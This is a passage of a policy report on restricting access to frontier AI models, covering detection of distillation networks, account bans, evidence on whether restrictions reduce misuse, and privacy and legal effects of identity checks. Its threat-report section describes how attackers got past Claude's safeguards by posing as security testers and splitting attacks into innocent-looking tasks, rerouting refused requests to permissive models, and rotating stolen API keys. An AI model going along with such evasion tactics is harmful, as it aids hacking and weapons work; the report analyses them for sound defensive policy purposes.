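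The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, although some of the agencies' evidence may come from the same American companies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories. It is also unclear how much these laboratories depend on distillation. Anthropic attributes their rapid progress "in significant part" to it, but EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* that the published figures do not measure its role in China's AI sector.

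### Finding linked accounts

A limit on each account's use would not have stopped the Alibaba campaign. Its 29 million exchanges come to about 1,150 per account, or roughly 14 a day if the campaign lasted 80 days. Many programmers exceed that, so the provider has to look for signs that different accounts belong to the same operation.

Providers can start by looking for accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. If accounts A and B use the same card, and B and C use the same device, all three may belong to one reseller, even though A and C share nothing directly. If an investigator confirms that B is fraudulent, A and C are worth checking too. This method can also implicate innocent people, because students share a university network and colleagues share a company card. An unusual link, such as one personal card paying for 200 accounts in different names, is much better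 evidence than a common one.

Timing can connect accounts that share no card or device. Anthropic inferred from the synchronised requests of DeepSeek's accounts that a program was dividing the work among them to increase speed and avoid detection. One reseller network, which controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, made such coordination harder to see by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing such a network would also cut off customers who use it for ordinary tasks, such as getting help with an essay.

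A provider can also compare prompts across accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Similar wording alone isn't enough evidence, because a popular online tutorial could lead thousands of people to copy the same prompt. Anthropic therefore also considers the number of requests and whether they concentrate on abilities that would be valuable for training. It has built a separate detector for prompts meant to draw out the model's reasoning.

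Resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so one company may see only part of a network. Anthropic says industry partners helped confirm some of its findings, and it now shares technical clues with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House has also promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, PC Gamer reports.

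Anthropic has also tried to make fake accounts harder to open by strengthening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Access from an unsupported place can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes. The company is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. This could be difficult because a clear explanation that helps a customer may be equally good training data.

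### Bans, replacements and mistakes

Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, a new one takes its place. Bans can still make the business more expensive. If a network needs a constant number of working accounts, then

new accounts needed per day = accounts in use ÷ average number of days before a ban

A network of 20,000 accounts that each last 30 days must replace about 670 accounts a day. If the provider detects each account after three days, that rises to about 6,700 a day. Each new account may require another phone number and payment method, so faster detection could make some resellers unprofitable. Faster detection does less to stop a laboratory that values the answers highly or pays with stolen cards, which ClawBeat lists among the methods in the September allegations.

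Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese news site Huxiu that cites Anthropic's share prospectus. The figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many banned users were in blocked countries.

Users appealed 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. If 11% of all the bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. But some legitimate users may not have appealed. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. Huxiu reports that Chinese users have shared templates for appeal letters since 2024, including advice on how to explain unusual logins.

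Some users in China have tried to work out which behaviour leads to a ban by comparing their network addresses, time zones and languages. One wrote to Claude only in English at first, but gradually relaxed and began using Chinese. After more than a year, Anthropic closed the account because its system had classified the user as under 18.

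## Judging whether restrictions reduce misuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, which shows that it enforces its rules but not how much harm it prevented. Some banned users may have opened new accounts the same day or moved to another company's model, and others never planned any harm.

A restriction reduces misuse if fewer harmful acts happen than would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison. A company could take accounts that look equally suspicious, ask a random half of them for identity documents, and count how many in each half later do something harmful. But if someone left and did the same thing with another model, the company would wrongly count that as a success. To include these cases, researchers would need figures from outside the company, such as the number of computer break-ins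 that victims report.

No published study appears to have measured whether any restriction on a frontier model reduces misuse. The study of ChatGPT's traces in scientific papers comes closest, but it measured ordinary use in blocked countries, not harm. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, found no apparent plans even for the simpler task of systematically testing how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack.

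AI companies have also given outsiders little to verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that hasn't defined this can add a check and call it a success regardless of the result. The scores cover written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

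The most detailed public figures on AI-assisted hackers come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The paper analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures can't show whether Anthropic's restrictions were failing, because nobody knows how many such accounts there would have been without the restrictions.

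### A simple calculation

Suppose that people make 100 serious attempts to misuse a model, and that 40 of them come from the group a rule excludes. The check stops 60% of those 40. Of the people it stops, 70% switch to another model that is good enough for their purpose. Then

attempts prevented = 100 × 0.40 × 0.60 × (1 − 0.70) = 7.2

The company could truthfully announce that it had stopped 24 attempts, but the rule would prevent only about 7. These invented numbers illustrate that the percentages multiply, so one unfavorable percentage is enough to make a rule nearly useless. The rule would prevent only 1.2 attempts if either 95% of the people stopped could switch or the check stopped 10% of the excluded group instead of 60%.

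The table applies the same formula to different aims, again with invented numbers.

| Aim and type of rule | Attempts from the restricted group | Share the check stops | Share of those who switch | Prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime by individuals, citizenship rule | 40 | 60% | 70% | 7 |
| Crime by individuals, identity check for everyone | 100 | 60% | 70% | 18 |
| Spying by a rival state, country and ownership rules | 100 | 10% | 70% | 3 |
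| Distillation by a rival's laboratories, country and ownership rules | 100 | 10% | 20% | 8 |

A citizenship rule against individual criminals can prevent at most 40 of the 100 attempts, because the other 60 come from people it admits. Checking everyone removes that limit. The result then depends mostly on whether criminals switch to other models, since one who only wants help with a phishing email has many to choose from.

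When the aim is to stop a rival state from spying, country and ownership rules cover all the attempts by definition. But a state agency can afford front companies and bought accounts, so the share of attempts that the checks stop matters most. With 30 attempts, raising that share from 10% to 30% would triple the number prevented, from 3 to 9.

A laboratory that wants to distil the best model has few substitutes, as long as rival developers keep it out too. The weak point is again the share of misuse that restrictions stop, but counting stopped attempts is misleading here because a laboratory can already have half the answers it wanted when the developer bans it. The effect of a ban therefore depends mostly on how quickly the developer detects the campaign. If a laboratory plans to collect answers at a steady rate for 100 days, a lasting ban on day 20 denies it 80% of them, while a ban on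 day 90 denies it only 10%.

The calculation leaves out people who never try because they expect a check. It also counts a switch to a weaker model as a complete failure of the rule, which understates the rule's effect.

### Cases from company threat reports

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

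Anthropic's rules already excluded this group, because the company did not serve China. The hackers got past Claude's training by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the company traced and banned the accounts and warned affected organisations.

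Monitoring caught the hackers in this case. A passport check might have slowed them, but a government can issue passports to its own agents. A check on how they intended to use the model would have been more relevant, since their deception depended on posing as security professionals. A state could create a front company that met the conditions of Anthropic's current cyber programme, but it would have to start a year ahead because of the rule on business registrations.

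The table adds cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Who used the model | Already excluded? | What exposed or limited the activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers | Yes | Monitoring of sustained attacks | A handful of break-ins before the bans |
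| Reseller platform serving virologists | Yes | A biology classifier, then an investigation | Operator returned within days |
| Bird flu researcher | Yes | Classifiers on the stronger models | Weeks of work, but only with weak models |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Yes | Blocked requests and an internal investigation | Bans, after the group had built its own offline tools |
| Hacktivist with stolen API keys | Unclear; the keys belonged to real customers | Anthropic's investigation | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
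| French advertising agency running fake news sites | No | An investigation that linked the sites to one account | Removal before the sites found a real audience |
| Suspected North Korean hackers | Yes, if the suspicion is right | Overlap with a security company's findings | Bans; no sign of new abilities from the model |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Yes, if based in China | ChatGPT's refusal to plan a smear campaign | Campaign apparently went ahead without it |

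Most of these users came from places that the companies do not serve, so the country block had already failed to stop them. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also describes accounts that probably originated in China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs. But threat reports cover only people who got in and whom the company later noticed. A hacker who gave up when asked for a passport would not appear in them. The cases therefore show that excluded people can get access, but they cannot be used to estimate what proportion do.

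The companies do not say that an identity check exposed any of the eight, but ordinary account details sometimes helped. OpenAI connected another group of users to known Chinese hacking operations partly because someone had reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages.

The French agency is a genuine company in a country that Anthropic serves, so it would pass every check on status. Only its behaviour revealed the misuse. It published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites that looked like independent local newspapers.

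The hacktivist, who attacked European political parties and media, ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Criminals can also steal the result of an identity check. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that sent victims to imitation verification pages connected to a real check. When a victim completed the check, the group took over the verified session.

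Monitoring also fails sometimes, because a request is ambiguous or the company notices misuse too late. A customer of one reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifier allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In Mali, a subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

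### Switching to another model

Some of these users had other models they could use. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. In other prompts the user described teams that ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. A company that counted refusals would record a success here, although the campaign apparently went ahead. The campaign seems to have achieved little, because most of the posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention.

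When Claude was likely to refuse a biology question, the reseller platform for virologists automatically sent it to a more permissive model. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu also switched models after trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards worked, but some of the extraction effort moved to a competitor's model.

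Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If the same lag applies to the ability an attacker needs, a restriction on a model released in January would lose most of its value at some point between May and August. In the calculation above, the share of people who can switch would then rise from perhaps 70% towards 100%.

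How far open-weight models lag behind the leading American ones varies widely by task, so a single figure in months can mislead. In tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but well behind the leading American models. Someone planning advanced attacks would have lost a lot of capability by switching from those models to Kimi K3. Someone doing simpler work might have lost nothing, since an earlier Kimi model also found the flaws from the Fable 5 jailbreak.

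Developers can build safeguards into open-weight models, but Ansari points out that further training can remove them. The UK institute warns that the growing hacking capabilities of these models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anyone judging an American restriction on hacking help must therefore consider what the best available open-weight model can do, and reassess the restriction whenever a better one appears.

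Switching can also make attacks harder for defenders to detect. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could warn victims because the hackers were using its computers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen the attack.

### Evidence from finance

Banks and company-formation agents have checked customers for decades, so researchers know more about how well their checks work. International standards require company-formation agents to establish who their customers really are. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe an experiment testing the rules on shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 agents in over 180 countries.

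Of the replies, 48% did not ask for properly certified identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. The researchers varied the emails at random, so they could also measure what changed the firms' behaviour. Firms were no more likely to follow the international rules when reminded of them, and were less likely to do so when offered extra money to keep the owner's identity secret. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

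The closest parallel in AI is a reseller or small cloud company that earns money from each customer and expects nobody to check its compliance. The result suggests that publishing a rule for such companies will achieve little without inspections or penalties. It applies less to OpenAI or Anthropic, each of which runs one large, closely watched operation. The experiment tested whether firms asked for documents, but not whether asking reduced crime.

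Other estimates are closer to measuring the final result. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%.

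These low figures are a reason not to assume that widespread identity checks stop most abuse. But the amount seized doesn't measure how much crime the checks prevent. A drug dealer who cannot open a bank account may have to pay a launderer, hold cash that others can steal, or run a smaller business, and none of this counts as a seizure. Bank records also help the police with cases that end in a conviction but recover little money. The total amount of criminal money is also a rough guess. Measured in the same way, an AI restriction could look useless while making crime harder, or look successful because the company counted every ban.

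### Evidence from DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because they must find a few dangerous orders among many legitimate ones. Many of them compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested these checks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). With the FBI's approval, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work. Thirty-six of them sent the DNA, although a supplier checking its customers carefully might have asked why such a buyer needed it.

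The test measured how the suppliers handled a skilled buyer who knew how their screening worked, not how many less skilled people the checks deterred. It also tested both kinds of screening at once, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the customer check.

Still, the number of suppliers matters. Even if each one independently refused a malicious buyer 90% of the time, a buyer who tried all 38 suppliers would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that agreed (1 − 0.9³⁸). With only three suppliers, the chance would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). Refusals are not independent in practice, because the same false papers may pass or fail everywhere, but the difference is still large. Only a few companies make the most capable closed models, so strict checks could work well if all of those companies applied them. Once an open-weight model offers the same ability, an attacker no longer has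 to get past any supplier's checks.

### Raised costs, delay, attribution and lasting bans

Defenders of restrictions can accept most of this evidence and argue that a restriction can reduce harm without stopping people outright. Suppose that, in the original calculation, the 16.8 people who switch do a quarter less damage on average because their new model is worse or more expensive to run. That is equivalent to preventing another 4.2 attempts, for a total of 11.4 instead of 7.2.

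Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the bird flu researcher spent weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help these models gave to be limited and mostly clerical. But the classifiers restricted content rather than identity, and the country block had not kept the researcher out.

How much an attacker loses by switching to a weaker model depends on how useful the stronger one was. In its cyber cases of October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given hackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, so losing access would mainly have slowed them down. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals whose attacks on many victims would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. If that is right, strong models have become more useful to attackers, and denying attackers access matters more, at least until open-weight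 models catch up.

Delaying misuse helps if defenders use the time to fix their systems. The best evidence that tight access can delay misuse comes from a criminal group that tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. The group broke into an AI vendor's systems and attacked roughly 30 other AI companies in about four days, but never reached the model. Anthropic also reports that only one of the misuse cases it published for December 2025 to August 2026, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is limited evidence that restrictions work, because Fable was publicly available for only about two months of that period and had stronger safeguards, while Mythos had few users.

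A verified passport could help with attribution (working out who is responsible) by giving the police a name where a network address leads only to a rented server. This may deter people who have a job and a reputation to lose. In the published cases, though, Anthropic learned most from what users did and typed. It identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Stolen keys and borrowed accounts can make attribution worse by pointing to an innocent customer.

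Knowing who the user is helps most when the request is ambiguous. Two researchers used Claude to study toxins that could become either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's classifier largely let their requests through, as the company had intended. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could block dangerous uses of such work without also blocking beneficial ones, and that it would need evidence about the user and their institution. But that evidence is also imperfect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding all those institutions would have stopped many harmless projects along with a few worrying ones.

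A ban linked to a verified person should last longer than a ban on an email address. Without such a link, banned users can return easily. OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation it calls "Stop News" in 2024, but the operation was using ChatGPT again in 2025. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026, and within weeks was working on it through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. An identity check helps against such users only if new identities are expensive or hard to find.

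AI companies could test whether restrictions reduce misuse without a full study of harm. They could publish how many banned operators they catch again within, say, 90 days, and compare operators who had passed an identity check with similar operators who had not. This count would miss people who returned unnoticed or moved to another model, but it would be better evidence than the number of bans.

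## Effects on privacy, free expression and equal treatment

A ban on a verified person lasts longer than a ban on an email address because somebody has kept a record of who that person is. Keeping such records puts every verified user at some risk, although few will misuse a model. Nationality rules cause a different harm, since they turn people away for something they did not choose and can rarely change.

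### Stored documents and face scans

In September 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, taken from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for other businesses. Krebs (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that the files include infrared and ultraviolet images, which could help a forger make licences that pass an automated check. A breach at one vendor can therefore weaken identity checks at companies that have never lost data.

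In November six members of Congress wrote to IDScan.net, Persona and three other ID verification vendors, telling them to collect, store and share as little personal information as possible (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). Persona checks IDs for OpenAI and Anthropic. IDScan.net had kept every scan by default, and customers on its basic plan could not change this. Krebs also cites a survey of 26 ID-scanning vendors, and ten of them published nothing about how long they keep the images.

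A vendor that deletes an identity document right after checking it can't leak it later. But keeping the document makes appeals easier to decide, and keeping a record of the user's face can help the vendor detect that one person has opened 50 accounts. Detecting duplicate accounts requires only a template, which is a set of facial measurements, rather than a photo. Templates are sensitive too, because people can't replace their faces after a leak.

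Anthropic's contract limits what Persona may do with users' images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page on verification does not specify the period. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 covers face templates as well as ID scans and selfies.

In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an open server. The files showed that its software offers 269 different checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, says that the files were code already present on users' devices and that each client chooses its own checks. Malwarebytes'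 *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports the company's statement that the site held no customer data. The files still matter to users, who can't see which of the 269 checks OpenAI or Anthropic has chosen.

People who dispute a decision may face the greatest risk. In 2025 hackers took the government IDs of about 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord from a contractor that handled customer support. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Anthropic reviews appeals on Persona's system without copying the images, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

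### Connecting a name to a question

A user's account links the passport they show Persona to the questions they ask Claude, even though Persona does not need to see the questions and Anthropic does not store the passport. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and political views, and a leak or a court order could reveal who asked those questions.

Defenders of identity checks can argue that most paying customers have already given up their anonymity by using a bank card. This argument is good for people who pay with their own card but weaker for those who use a free plan or an employer's account. A passport also identifies a user with far more certainty than a card shared by several relatives.

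The 2024 plan to verify cloud customers was meant to keep foreign hackers off American servers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, supported that aim but warned that companies would keep copies of documents to satisfy auditors, and that journalists and dissidents would be among those exposed (CDT 2024). It also argued that the proposed reports on AI training would break the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before a cloud company hands over customer records. The Global Network Initiative objected that large stores of customer data would attract hackers and government demands.

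China has gone much further. Its Cybersecurity Law has required many online services to verify users' real identities since 2017, usually through a phone number registered to an ID card. In July 2025 the government added a voluntary scheme that checks a person's documents and issues an online ID, which the user can show to a website without giving a name. This is more private than uploading a passport to Persona in that fewer companies hold the document. But the state runs the scheme, so it can link a person's accounts at different companies.

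Anthropic and OpenAI verify the identity of only some users, and American investigators normally need legal process to learn who a user is. The two systems would become more alike if the US government required companies to verify every user and report routinely to officials.

### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

The safety case for storing prompts is stronger than the case for storing passports, because misuse appears in prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a storage rule introduced with Fable 5. To use the model, organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic normally keeps neither prompts nor answers, had to accept storage for 30 days. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

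Some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work, and a system that deletes each version immediately can't detect the pattern. Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default. Approved reviewers could read them in cases such as an automated safety flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

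Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that their privacy duties prevented them from accepting Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that Anthropic changed its policy within three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still searches for signs of misuse, but it sends any warning to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. The company planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until it was ready. Under Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, other organisations must still accept 30-day retention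 unless Anthropic authorises an exception.

The new arrangement has customers review the evidence of misuse themselves. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it works less well if the customer is the attacker. The arrangement also favours large organisations. More than 100 companies, including major US banks, helped design it, while a freelance journalist with a personal subscription has no equivalent.

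### Proving a fact without giving a name

An anonymous credential could remove much of the conflict between verification and privacy. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks someone's documents once and digitally signs a set of facts about them, which the person keeps on their phone. When a company asks whether they are over 18, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company learns that a trusted office has confirmed the person is over 18, but it doesn't learn their name or birthday.

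An ordinary signature would look the same every time, so companies could use it to track someone across services. Anonymous credentials prevent this tracking. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) requires that nobody can link two uses of a credential, even if the company and the issuing office pool their records. China's online ID does not offer that protection against the state. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes recent work at Google and Microsoft that builds anonymous credentials from the signatures on existing credentials, so governments might not have to reissue them.

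Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a version that proves only that the holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. In simplified form, the phone calculates

pseudonym = *F*(secret key, name of service)

where *F* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at Anthropic, so a ban there would last without Anthropic knowing who they are. OpenAI would see a different pseudonym and could not match the two.

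Requiring personhood credentials would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts for distillation, as would a limit of one account per passport. How much harder would depend on how many issuers Anthropic trusted, because someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts. Police could not use a credential's pseudonym to find a criminal's name, as they could with a passport check. Adler and colleagues list further risks, including unequal access to credentials and too much power for those who issue them.

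Adler and colleagues suggest building these credentials on top of digital driving licences, which OpenAI and Anthropic currently reject.

Nationality is harder to prove than personhood. *zk-X509* (2026) presents a scheme that can reveal the country on a person's digital certificate while hiding their name and ID number. But that country is not always the holder's country of citizenship. Estonia, for example, issues digital IDs to foreigners who have never lived there. Users also choose which facts to disclose, which is good for privacy but lets someone with two citizenships reveal only the convenient one, as they can with passports.

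| What the company wants to know | Can a credential prove it without a name? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| This is a real person with one account | Yes, with one trusted issuer | People can lend or sell credentials |
| The user is a Canadian citizen | Yes, if Canada issues the credential | The user may have another citizenship |
| The user is not a Chinese citizen | Only if the issuer knows every citizenship the user holds | Few governments have complete records of this |
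| The user is not a "foreign person" in US law | Yes, in principle | Several kinds of status count, and some can end |
| The user does not work for a foreign intelligence service | No | No issuer can reliably confirm it |

A nationality credential also gives less privacy to people from small countries. If a service has only one user from Tuvalu, "citizen of Tuvalu" identifies that person almost as well as a name. A company facing criminal penalties may also want to keep a copy of each passport in case the government later asks why it gave someone access. Anonymous credentials would be practical here only if Commerce accepted a stored proof as sufficient evidence.

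### Free expression

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, opposes the June order on similar grounds. It argues that people need access to tools like Claude to express themselves freely, and that governments can easily abuse export controls that lack clear standards. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

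The encryption cases support part of this argument. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post similar programs online for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were unconstitutional.

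Good legal authority supports treating the publication of source code as protected speech, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. A user of Fable 5 receives none of the model's code, so EFF has to extend the principle from publishing software to using it. No court had ruled on that extension by early December 2026.

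The user's right to receive information may be a better argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The right is well established for people in the United States, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech that anyone has a right to receive. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the chatbot company Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that early stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech.

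Foreigners' rights under the US Constitution depend on where they are. The Supreme Court has long recognised that the First Amendment protects foreigners living in the United States, so a Chinese student in Boston could challenge an access restriction on much the same grounds as an American classmate. In 2020 the court said that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights. A German user in Berlin therefore has little prospect of winning a free-speech claim in an American court. An American colleague could claim a right to hear from that user, but in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the court let the government refuse entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The government needed only a legitimate reason that appeared genuine.

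National security can also outweigh the rights of Americans. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although 170 million Americans used the app. Commerce could cite that case to defend an order like the one in June. But Congress had debated and passed the TikTok law, whereas Commerce restricted Fable 5 with a letter to one company.

A restriction can also be unconstitutional because of its motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or spy on Americans. Yeni Şafak's *US court blocks federal crackdown on AI firm Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge blocked those sanctions in March as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, argued with EFF and others that the First Amendment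 protects Anthropic's choices about how Claude behaves. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and CDT also supported Anthropic, and in its announcement the ACLU stressed the danger of combining AI with personal data bought from brokers. Those briefs concern the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, not who may use Claude. EFF suspects the June order may have been another punishment, but says it could have been "a misguided security measure".

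### Citizenship and national origin in US law

US law distinguishes citizenship, a legal status that can change, from national origin, the country that a person or their ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law on employment discrimination forbids employers to reject someone for their national origin, but not simply for lacking US citizenship. An employer still breaks that law by using a citizenship rule as a cover for national-origin discrimination. A laboratory that barred an American engineer because she was born in Shanghai would break the law unless an exception applied.

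A separate law from 1986 forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on student or work visas. It makes an exception when another law or a government contract requires the discrimination. Employers sometimes overestimate what export law requires. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export controls as a reason not to hire refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

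The law on customers is less clear. An 1866 statute gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", but courts disagree about whether it stops a private company from refusing customers because they are not citizens. A company that adopts a citizenship rule on its own initiative therefore takes a legal risk that it would not take under a valid government order. The Supreme Court has usually allowed the federal government to treat non-citizens differently, but states have much less freedom to do so.

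The June order covered all foreign persons, so it did not single out any nationality. A narrower order against Chinese citizens would not have restricted most foreigners, but it would have exposed people of Chinese descent to more suspicion. Customers trying to comply might have asked more questions of anyone with a Chinese name, including Americans.

People who qualify under a citizenship rule would still have to prove it. CDT points out that few documents can do this apart from a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. About half of Americans have no valid passport. The permanent resident in Texas could lawfully have used Fable 5 throughout June, but might have lost access if the provider accepted only passports.

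### Vetting foreign staff

Foreign employees of AI companies are a harder case than ordinary users because some of them can reach model weights or switch off safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, reports that officials had considered barring these employees from frontier models even before the June order. It argues for judging people individually and cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would remove many of the people who build the models and might lead some of them to work in China.

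Khawam and Schnabel propose adapting for AI companies the technology control plans that defence and chip companies already use. Such a plan specifies who may see controlled information and how the company protects it and screens staff. A company normally records who opened which file. But a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file, so an AI company would also record what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer.

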